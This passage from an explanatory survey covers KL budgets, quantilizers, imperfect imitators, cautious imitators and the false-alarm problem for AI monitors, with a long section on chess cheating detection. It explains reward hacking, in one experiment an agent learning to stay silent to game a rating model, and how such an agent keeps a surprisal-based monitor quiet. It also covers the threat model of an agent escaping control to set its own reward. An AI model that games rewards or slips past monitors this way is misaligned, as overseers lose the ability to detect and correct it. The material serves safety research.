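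In the third, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The cap kept this rate under control, and with tolerances above 60% the model found slightly better sequences than it did without the cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

These results show that engineers can set a rate of violations directly and still improve performance. But the violations were frequent and did little harm, and a tolerance above 60% has little to do with preventing disasters. None of the experiments used a model of human behavior as the safe policy.

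### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Most language-model training relies on a KL penalty instead of a ratio cap. Kwa and colleagues studied when this goes wrong. They write the proxy reward as

U = V + X,

where V is the real value of an output and X is the error in its score. The result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks at least as fast as some exponential e^(−ct), with c > 0. It is heavy-tailed if the probability shrinks more slowly than every such exponential.

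If the scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward while keeping its KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily small. It produces outputs with enormous scores slightly more often than the reference policy does and otherwise matches it.

For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for t above 1. An agent can exploit this by producing errors above t with probability 100/t.

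| Threshold t | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the agent | KL divergence, nats | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 0.13 | 200 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 200 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 200 |

The same gain requires less KL divergence as the threshold rises. With an exponential error whose mean is 1, a gain of 200 would require at least 195 nats. Capping the ratio of the agent's probabilities to the reference policy's also stops the exploit when the tail is heavy. In the example, a cap of 100 limits the average error to 20, which a 0.01-quantilizer would reach.

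Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If real value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy has almost the same average value, so the "catastrophe" is that training achieves nothing despite a very high reward. But harm can also be heavy-tailed, as financial losses often are. By the same theorem, applied to harm, a policy with almost no KL divergence can then cause arbitrarily large average losses.

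The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence are both more likely to grow, and real value may grow too. They worry more about training that holds divergence fixed, because an agent can then raise its reward by making rare hacks more extreme.

Light tails help only under further conditions. If the error and the real value are independent and both light-tailed, and real value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average real value grow without limit. Without independence, this gain can disappear. In one counterexample, outputs of ordinary value have noisy scores, while outputs of unusually high or low value have exact scores. The errors average zero at every level of value, but selecting for extremely high scores picks out ordinary outputs whose errors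 happen to raise their scores.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each model, and another 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot with Starling alone. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous.

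Sampling can miss very rare outputs, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and even if the scores are light-tailed, the errors may still depend on real value. Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimizing a reward model too hard makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the errors depend on real value, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

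Later work mostly agrees about the tails. Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were trained for. They had to create heavy tails to study them, for instance by raising the scores to powers as high as 10 while keeping their signs. When they then trained a small language model with a KL penalty, a higher proxy reward did not reliably mean a higher score from a stronger reward model. The two rose together more consistently with penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences. They also produced heavy-tailed scores by attacking a reward model's weaknesses, so a model with light tails on ordinary prompts can still have heavy tails under attack.

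*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) measured the scores of 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts and found both light and heavy tails. But its scores have a fixed maximum, and "heavy" means many answers score close to it. This is nearly the opposite of the rare, enormous scores in the theorem, so the finding doesn't contradict the earlier measurements.

They also tested best-of-n sampling with up to 1,024 answers on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. As n grew, the quality of the chosen answers typically rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With a limit based on chi-squared divergence, quality didn't fall, but it stopped improving early. Best-of-n never makes an answer more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so a cap on that ratio can keep rare disasters rare while ordinary answers get worse.

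## What if the model of human behavior is only approximate?

Quantilizers, ratio caps and KL budgets all keep an agent close to a reference policy, and their guarantees assume that engineers know that policy's probabilities exactly. Nobody knows these probabilities for people, so engineers must use an imitator, which is a model trained on recordings of people. Training brings the imitator close to human behavior, and these methods keep the agent close to the imitator, but neither step directly limits how far the agent can diverge from human behavior.

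"Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" (Cohen et al.) argues that the gap between the model and actual human behavior can be very wide, especially in new situations, and that an agent good at maximizing reward will exploit it.

### Close to the imitator but far from people

Their simplest example is a biased coin. Suppose people always choose tails, the imitator chooses heads 0.5% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.005 nats, and KL(agent‖imitator) is zero. But KL(agent‖people) is infinite, because the agent sometimes chooses heads, which people never do.

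KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees for ordinary distances that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. For probability distributions A, B and C, the KL divergences from A to B and from B to C can both be small even when the divergence from A to C is infinite.

Real imitators tend to err like the one in the example. Standard training minimizes KL(people‖imitator), which hardly penalizes an imitator for allowing actions that people never take. An imitator that spreads 1% of its probability over such actions incurs a penalty of only 0.01 nats per decision. An agent can then choose the one that earns the most reward. If the imitator gives that action the whole 1%, an agent that always takes it diverges from the imitator by 4.6 nats per decision.

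One might train the imitator to minimize KL(imitator‖people) instead. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove that with enough training runs in this direction, the student's divergence from its teacher comes within a constant factor of the best that any available student could achieve. However, the method requires the probabilities of the teacher's actions, and a recording of a person shows only which action the person took. The method is therefore better suited to imitating another AI model. The triangle inequality fails in this direction too, but if KL(imitator‖people) were finite, the imitator would never do anything that people never do, and neither would any agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator.

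### What a careful learner cannot rule out

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success in situations they don't cover. Cohen and colleagues consider what happens when an agent can benefit from an imitator's errors in such situations.

Their imitator is an idealized learner called Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that could predict what people do next. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. Each program then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average. No real computer could run this procedure, but it is a standard model of very careful, open-minded reasoning.

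Their Theorem 1 concerns an event that has never happened before, such as a courier's first delivery to a houseboat. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts what couriers do.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the first houseboat delivery. From then on, it predicts that couriers will do whatever earns nearly the maximum reward.
3. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits. These describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward, plus a fixed amount of code for finding a policy that reaches the target.
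4. Until a houseboat delivery happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favor one over the other. The second program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
5. Every program has a partner like this. At the first houseboat delivery, the imitator therefore gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight to the prediction that couriers will now maximize reward.
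6. An agent that starts maximizing reward at that moment has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ ln 2, or about 0.7 nats per bit.

(The published theorem divides Δ by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.)

The bound covers the rest of the agent's life, however long, because the switch adds to the divergence only once. It also holds no matter how careful the couriers are. Any simple, new event would work in place of the houseboat, since the agent can act exactly as the imitator does, which adds no divergence, until such an event happens.

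The smallest budget this defeats depends on Δ, which Cohen and colleagues do not calculate. They describe the fixed part as the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. If the whole description took 1,000 bits, the switch could take up to about 700 nats of divergence, and a lifetime budget of 10 nats might well prevent it. But 700 nats spread over a million steps is only 0.0007 nats per step, which would look like a strict limit to anyone thinking in terms of steps.

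The theorem also establishes only that a high-reward policy exists within the budget. This is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires harmful behavior and the agent can find that behavior. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that secures its reward permanently by escaping human control and setting the reward itself.

### Why more data helps so slowly

In the theorem, more recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events without precedent. Once a courier has delivered to a houseboat, for example, the agent has to wait for a different unprecedented event, which may take more bits to describe. So although more recordings should make the imitator more accurate, they don't necessarily allow a larger budget.

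Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because reaching a particular step counts as an event, and some steps are simple to describe. There is a power of two between any step number and its double, and describing step 2ⁿ takes little more information than describing n. After a million steps, the next power of two is 2²⁰, and after a trillion steps it is 2⁴⁰. Describing 40 takes about one bit more than describing 20, so a million times as much data adds roughly 0.7 nats to the complexity of the next such event.

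They draw a practical parallel to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets. The parallel is loose, because a trained network might process the millionth step exactly like the one before it, and then the agent could not exploit the step number.

### Total variation is a worse limit

Since KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, one might try limiting total variation distance, which does. If the imitator is within 0.05 of the people and the agent is within 0.1 of the imitator, the agent is within 0.15 of the people.

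But this guarantee offers little protection against rare disasters. Total variation ignores how rare an action was, so a limit of 0.1 on a whole run can let the probability of a disaster rise from one in a million to one in ten. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes reward under such a limit raises the probability only of reward-optimal actions. If those actions are the dangerous ones, the agent uses the entire limit to make them more likely, even when the imitator is perfect. With a perfect imitator, a finite limit on KL divergence would at least prevent actions that the human would never take.

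### The teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. In a written conversation between a teacher and a student, the agent wrote the teacher's lines and unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a second model scored how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

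They also used unmodified Mixtral as the imitator and measured how far the agent diverged from it. They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it stopped restraining the agent once the agent had found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. So they built a hard divergence budget into the agent's network. For each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the network's output with Mixtral's probabilities so that the divergence matched that amount. They trained three agents with a budget of 10 nats per episode and three with 20, leaving out a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned to earn much less reward.

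The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the rating model gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent could firmly establish this pattern and also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole budget to establish silence and succeeded only some of the time.

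In both cases, most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came in the first few replies. After several empty lines in a row, Mixtral gives a high probability to another, so continuing the pattern adds almost no divergence.

The researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent named first, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

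| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against unmodified Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against unmodified Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The larger budget produced a worse and simpler teacher. Doubling the episode length with the same total budget halved the average divergence per token but did not make the teacher more normal. Empty replies stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and became more frequent for the 20-nat agents. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence rather than divergence per token.

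They also estimated how far the agent had diverged from real teachers. If an agent always does something that people do in only one of 22,000 conversations, its KL divergence from people is at least 10 nats, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. They find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly give no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent is probably more than 10 nats from real teachers, even though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral.

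This is a guess, since nobody counted silent teachers. The arithmetic also assumes an agent that is always silent, but the 10-nat agents sometimes spoke. If an agent is silent in half its conversations, the same conclusion holds only if silence is rarer than about one in two billion among real teachers. Mixtral also learned from written text, which probably includes blank templates and broken transcripts, so some of the probability it assigns to empty lines may accurately reflect its data.

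The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behavior that people would rarely show, while incurring only a small penalty for diverging from the imitator. It did not test whether behavior that earns near-maximal reward is generally simple, or whether agents wait for unprecedented events. Cohen and colleagues wrote in their 2025 conference paper that systems at the time were too weak to show the exact failure they theorized. Better imitators might predict teachers' behavior more accurately, but better optimizers would also be better at finding the remaining errors.

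### How the alarm goes quiet

The same thing can happen to a runtime monitor that scores each step by its surprisal. Suppose the imitator gives the first empty reply a probability of 1%, the second 10%, the third 50%, and each later one 95%. The surprisals are 4.6, 2.3 and 0.7 nats, then 0.05 for each later reply. After 30 empty replies, the total is 9 nats, and more than half of it came from the first.

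A monitor that averages surprisal over the last ten replies would therefore rate the teacher as very normal. A monitor that looks for a single large surprisal could detect the problem only at the first reply, and even that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary writing, which contains many words that a language model gave a probability below 1%. Total surprisal over the whole run is no more useful, because silence is easier to predict than conversation and its total soon falls below that of normal behavior.

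A perfect model of people would have some of the same trouble. A person who has ignored eight remarks will probably ignore the ninth, so each further silence is unsurprising given the earlier ones. But if real teachers almost never start behaving this way, a perfect model would assign a much higher surprisal to the first few silences than an approximate model does.

One alternative is to keep a running total of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the agent's probability for each action divided by the imitator's. In the example, an agent that always chose silence would reach a total of 9 nats after 30 replies, and the total would keep rising slowly instead of falling back to normal. If the imitator produced the actions, the chance of the total ever reaching 9 would be at most 1 in 8,000. But this false-alarm rate applies only to the imitator's own behavior, and a harmless agent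 with a different style would eventually reach 9 nats.

Another option is to check behavior at more than one scale. In a forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' work, one commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. Checking such images at several resolutions can help, so the commenter suggested checking both single tokens and a summary of the whole text. "The teacher ignored the student for the entire lesson" would be a strange summary even though nearly every line was predictable. The commenter noted that someone would have to test whether a model gives such summaries a low probability.

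### An imitator that asks for help

To close the gap, Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the reference policy. That imitator gives each action the lowest probability from any credible model and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. Suppose three models of the couriers are credible:

| | Hands over | Leaves with neighbor | Takes to depot | Throws |
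|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 25% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Model B | 65% | 30% | 4.99% | 0.01% |
| Model C | 72% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| Cautious imitator | 65% | 24% | 4% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 93%, so it asks a courier 7% of the time. If one of the three models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than real couriers do. It follows that

KL(agent‖people) ≤ KL(agent‖cautious imitator),

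so any budget measured from the imitator is at least as strict when measured from the people. The coin example can no longer occur, because one credible model that rules out heads is enough to rule it out for the agent. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

In a new situation, the credible models may disagree so much that the lowest probability any of them gives each action is close to zero. No policy can then stay within a small budget, so the agent must be free to refuse to act, and ideally it asks a person for help. In long tasks, even rare requests make an interruption likely. An agent that asks for help on 1% of its tokens would write a 500-token answer without interruption less than 1% of the time.

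#### The guarantees and their price

A number α between 0 and 1 determines which models count as credible. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models, which makes the imitator safer but increases the number of requests. Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this trade-off, where w is the weight that the correct model has at the start:

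- The correct model stays credible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and there are N possible actions, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most N(24/w + 12)/α³.

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink toward zero, but the total number of requests can still grow without limit. If the probability fell as 1/√t, for instance, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 2 million times in the first trillion.

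The second bound is far too loose to predict how often the imitator will ask in practice. In the travel-agency simulation, there were 531,441 candidate models and α was 10⁻¹⁴. If the candidates started with equal weights, the correct model had less than a one-in-100-million chance of ever losing its credibility, but the bound on the sum comes to about 10⁵⁰. The imitator asked about 487 times per run.

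The bound on unlikely disasters has the same weakness. With these numbers, it falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−6×10¹⁹). For events that the demonstrator would never cause, the bound is exactly zero as long as the correct model stays credible. So the theory is most useful for acts that people never commit, and of little use for acts they commit once in a million tries.

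All of this requires the correct model to be among the candidates, which is often unrealistic for a human demonstrator. No one has a practical way to run the method with models as complex as people. Its proponents also concede that staying close to human behavior limits how far an agent can surpass people. One forum commenter objected that an agent might cure malaria or win a chess game through steps no person would think of, and that people can judge such results more easily than they can say which steps are normal.

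#### How rarely can an agent ask?

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, requests become rare because the imitator starts with a list of candidate models of human behavior that includes the correct one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that some such assumption is necessary. They study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do but never sees how risky its actions were. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty.

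The outlook is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, where mistakes are tolerable. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which both the rate of asking the mentor for help and the extra risk of catastrophe go to zero over time. Their guarantee also requires that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation be nearly as safe in similar ones. That is plausible for a courier at two similar doors, but less so when a small detail, such as a patient's allergy, changes which action is safe.

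Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent that has no model of human behavior. It maximizes reward but hands control to a trusted mentor when something looks too new. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a terrible reward of −L. After any simple, unprecedented event, a careful learner cannot rule out that −L comes next. If L is large enough, this possibility lowers the agent's expected reward below a threshold, and the mentor takes over. The agent in Theorem 1 can exploit a careful learner's inability to rule things out, but here that inability leads the agent to hand over control.

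They prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the number of bits needed to describe an event and C is a constant, the agent will never cause that event before a mentor does. Preventing events that take ten more bits to describe requires an L about 1,000 times as large, which also raises their bound on the number of safety handovers about 1,000 times. The agent avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones, and it might build a successor that lacks the safeguard. Like the cautious imitator, the agent exists only in theory, because nobody could compute its beliefs.

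### Using a handful of models

An obvious approximation is to train several imitators and take the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. The silent teacher case illustrates the risk, because several language models trained on similar text would probably all give some probability to a run of empty lines, and the lowest could still be high enough to exploit.

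Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a practical method that resembles this one. It takes k models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody has to know which. The program picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities).

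If consensus sampling rejects R answers in a row, it gives no answer. The chance that it gives an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would have released such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none. It gave no answer to 37% of the prompts with R = 1, but answered all of them with R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%.

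The method works when the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same answers. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, especially in long texts, and the method would then rarely answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that, after R rejections, flips a coin to decide whether to return nothing or one of the rejected answers. The variant is more useful, but it sometimes returns an answer that the original would have withheld.

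Other researchers apply the same caution to the reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) scores each answer by the lowest of several reward estimates and keeps a KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a single reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Policies trained on its rewards did better without a KL penalty than with one. A cautious reward gives the agent less reason to exploit the imitator's errors, though it doesn't correct them. It might have stopped the silent teacher, but only if it rated an empty reply below a normal one.

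A monitor could also use the cautious imitator's rule and score each action by its surprisal under whichever credible human model gives it the lowest probability. If one of the models is correct, this score is never lower than the true surprisal, so the monitor would flag everything that a perfect model would flag at the same threshold. It would also flag many ordinary actions when the models disagreed, which is most likely in new situations.

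## How many alarms would be false?

Suppose a company runs an agent a million times a day, and ten of those runs are dangerous. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% catches nine of them. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless runs, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is true.

Bayes' rule gives the share of true alarms for any monitor:

P(dangerous | alarm) = pD / [pD + (1 − p)F],

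where p is the share of runs that are dangerous, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 9 in a million | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one true alarm a day. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million for half the alarms to be true. Conformal calibration would need more than 111,000 harmless runs to guarantee a rate that low.

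This problem can be easy to miss in experiments because so many of their runs fail. FIPER, in its best setting with a conformal guarantee, caught 72% of robot failures and flagged 16% of successes. With those rates, 82% of alarms would be true if half of all runs failed, but only about one alarm in 22,000 would be true if one run in 100,000 were dangerous.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about computer break-ins. Axelsson concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. The journal version (Axelsson, 2000) gives a medical example. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The result surprises people because they judge the test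 by its accuracy and forget how rare the disease is.

### What security teams face now

*Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (TechSpective, 2026) describes a Ponemon Institute survey which found that the average organization gets 4,330 security alerts a day. Seven people investigate 37% of them. Each person therefore investigates about 230 alerts a day, which leaves about two minutes per alert in an eight-hour day.

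The average may not describe a typical team. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) puts the median at roughly 100 alerts a day and the mean at close to 1,000, because a few very large organizations raise the mean. Companies that sell security products paid for both surveys, and both count all alerts, including true ones. A third survey, also backed by a vendor and reported in Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025), measured the time spent on false alarms and found that teams average 14.1 hours a week.

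Prophet Security also reports that a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. At that pace, the 10,000 daily alarms in the example would occupy more than 1,500 people full-time. With a false-alarm rate of nine in a million, three people could investigate every alarm.

### Harmless reasons to be unusual

A rate of nine in a million allows almost no harmless behavior that is improbable under the human model, but such behavior has several common causes.

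One cause of false alarms is skill. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first took the 37th move of the second game for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, AlphaGo's model of human play gave the move a probability of roughly one in 10,000. That is a surprisal of 9.2 nats, compared with 6.9 for the courier who throws a parcel over the gate, so a monitor based on surprisal would have rated the move as more alarming than the thrown parcel.

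AlphaGo could play such a move because it learned from more than human games. According to Google DeepMind, it first trained on thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. One of its networks selects moves, and another predicts who will win. The prediction separates a brilliant move from a blunder that people would find equally unlikely. This works in Go because the rules determine who has won. If an agent's reward is flawed, a similar prediction could rate a hack highly.

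Waymo's driverless cars are a more recent case, since they crash less often than people and so must sometimes drive differently.

New tools and surroundings also make behavior look strange, as the crumpled towel did for the robot monitors, and the resulting false alarms come all at once. If a company gives 5% of its agents a new payment system that the monitor doesn't recognize, 50,000 harmless runs could set off alarms on the first day, even if the monitor had raised few alarms for months.

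False alarms also occur when the demonstrations leave out some groups of people. A model trained on sighted office workers would score a blind user's keystrokes as unusual, and would probably also flag an agent that worked through a screen reader.

Emergencies are harder to deal with because the right action may be one that people almost never take. A courier who smells smoke should drop the parcel and bang on the neighbors' doors. A perfect model of human behavior would predict this response to smoke, but a model trained on ordinary deliveries has little or no smoke in its training data. If one run in 100,000 contains a real emergency and the monitor flags the correct response each time, that alone produces ten false alarms a day, more than the nine true ones. Automatically stopping the agent during an emergency could also cause the harm the monitor is supposed to prevent.

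### How chess officials detect cheating

Chess has a working cheating-detection system that compares players' moves with a statistical model of human play and faces these problems. Computer programs called engines play far better than any human, so a player who secretly consults one will make unusually good moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, designed the only detection method that FIDE, the International Chess Federation, has approved.

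The basic measure is how often a player chooses the move a chess engine ranks first. Regan (2025) reports in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* that a strong amateur, rated near 2100, should match the engine about 50 times in 100 moves. The expected figure rises only from 39 at a rating of 1400 to 61 at 2800, roughly the world champion's level.

A quick screening test compares each player with the average for their rating. The full test takes the individual positions into account, since in some of them almost anyone would find the best move. It works roughly as follows:

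1. An engine evaluates the legal moves in each position the player faced.
2. The model gives each move a probability. In one version of the formula, from *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, the probability of move i is p₁ raised to the power exp[(δᵢ/s)ᶜ]. Here p₁ is the probability of the best move, and δᵢ is how much worse move i is. The numbers s and c depend on the player's rating and describe how well the player notices small differences and avoids big mistakes.
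3. Adding up the probabilities of the best moves gives the expected number of matches, and the same probabilities give its standard deviation.
4. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the player beat the expectation. Regan lowers it by 10–15% because moves within a game are not fully independent.

If the best move has a probability of 40%, for example, an equally good move also has 40%, and a move for which (δᵢ/s)ᶜ is 1 has about 8%. The final z-score also uses two other tests, one of which measures the size of the player's errors.

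Regan's test is narrower than the other measures of departure in the field because it reacts only to departures toward an engine's play. Surprisal would be high for a terrible move as well as for a suspiciously good one. Chess officials avoid many false alarms because they know what cheating looks like. Someone who monitors an agent for unknown dangers does not have this advantage.

### Why the threshold is so strict

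FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) presume that a player has cheated if the z-score exceeds 5.00 in an in-person game or 4.25 in an online game, even with no other evidence. The player then has to prove innocence. An honest player would exceed 5.00 about once in 3.5 million tries and 4.25 about once in 94,000.

The base rate explains both numbers. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) estimates that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheat in person, and between one in 50 and one in 100 online. The table uses the lower rate in each case.

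| z-score | Honest players who reach it | Odds of cheating, in person | Odds of cheating, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 to 13 | 7 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 3 to 1 | 300 to 1 |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 9 to 1 | 900 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 350 to 1 | 35,000 to 1 |

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) requires "comfortable satisfaction" that an athlete is guilty. Regan interprets this as odds between 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1, and both of FIDE's thresholds fall in that range.

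These odds assume that every cheat reaches the threshold. If only a tenth of them do, the odds fall tenfold. If the z-scores are accurate, one honest player in 31,574 scores above 4 no matter how many cheats the test misses. This contradicts Regan's argument that the odds stay the same because a less sensitive test would also flag fewer honest players.

The number of false alarms also depends on how many results are tested. Regan counts almost 100,000 player results a year in FIDE's prize-giving events. If all of them were honest, about three a year would still reach a z-score of 4, and one would reach 5 every 35 years. At a company with a million runs a day, a harmless run would reach 5 every three or four days, which would be manageable.

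However, reaching such a score takes a lot of evidence. Suppose a player who would normally match the engine on half of moves uses it just enough to match on 60%. In a simple coin-flip model, the expected z-score is 2 after 100 moves and reaches 5 only after 625, or about 25 games. A chess federation can wait that long, but a monitor that has to stop a bank transfer must decide before the transfer goes through.

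The probabilities also depend on the scores following a bell curve far out into its tail. Regan checks this with millions of trials on artificial players assembled from real games. Developers of agent monitors would have to run a similar check before claiming that a z-score of 5 means a one in 3.5 million chance.

Wrong ratings can still cause false alarms. During the pandemic, young players kept improving while their official ratings stayed the same. If a child plays 400 points above an outdated rating, Regan's figures imply about six extra matches per 100 moves. Over nine games, that raises the expected z-score from 0 to almost 2, so about one such child in 60 would reach a z-score of 4. Regan spent much of the pandemic estimating how strong these players were.

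### Disputed cases

Crude versions of the test have led to cheating accusations over play that appears innocent. ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?* recounts how Regan examined an earlier claim that former world champion Vladimir Kramnik had matched an engine on more than 80% of moves. The figure was correct, but many of the moves were forced, and his match rate on the rest was quite normal.

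In 2022, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, cast suspicion on Hans Niemann after losing to him in St. Louis. Regan found Niemann's recent play within the expected range for his rating, as Time reported, but did not treat this as proof of innocence. He also largely endorsed a separate Chess.com report about Niemann.

Officials sometimes disqualify players without claiming to know that they cheated. *FIDE World University Championship Participants Disqualified Without 'Proof Of Actual Cheating'* describes an online event that disqualified players based on Regan's statistics, data from the playing site, video and expert opinion. The rules stated that neither FIDE nor the site was claiming that these players had cheated.

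The most serious dispute began when Kramnik himself started publishing statistics on other players' winning streaks, accuracy and performance ratings in online chess. Some of the lists appeared under the heading "Cheating Tuesdays", a play on the weekly tournament Titled Tuesday. Kramnik said the figures were preliminary and called for an investigation. In July 2026, FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) found him guilty of bullying and, by a majority, of reckless accusations. It banned him for two years, with the second year suspended.

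Long winning streaks look more suspicious than they are. A player who wins 90% of games has only a 0.5% chance of winning the next 50 in a row, but should have about five streaks of at least 50 over 10,000 games. When the grandmaster David Smerdon applied Kramnik's settings to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com, he found that their streaks were consistent with normal variation. The FIDE panel pointed out that a search for such streaks inevitably singles out people who play long series of games while streaming. An agent that runs a million times a day likewise has a million chances a day to do something improbable.

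The panel was divided on the law. Its chairman, Khaled Arfa, argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, and that investigators had seen too little of Kramnik's method to refute it. FIDE said the case had not settled whether the method was scientifically valid, because Kramnik had not fully disclosed it. According to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026), the CAS scheduled his appeal hearing for December 4, 2026.

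The people under suspicion suffered. Grandmaster David Navara told FIDE of panic attacks and trouble sleeping. Daniel Naroditsky, whom Kramnik had repeatedly accused, died in October 2025 of what a toxicology report found to be an accidental overdose. *Chess federation suspends former world champion* (Brown, 2026) quotes him as saying in his last livestream that whenever he started doing well, "people assume the worst of intentions". A falsely accused agent has no reputation to lose in this way, but when a monitor judges people's work along with an agent's, its false alarms can hurt those people.

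### Making false alarms cheaper
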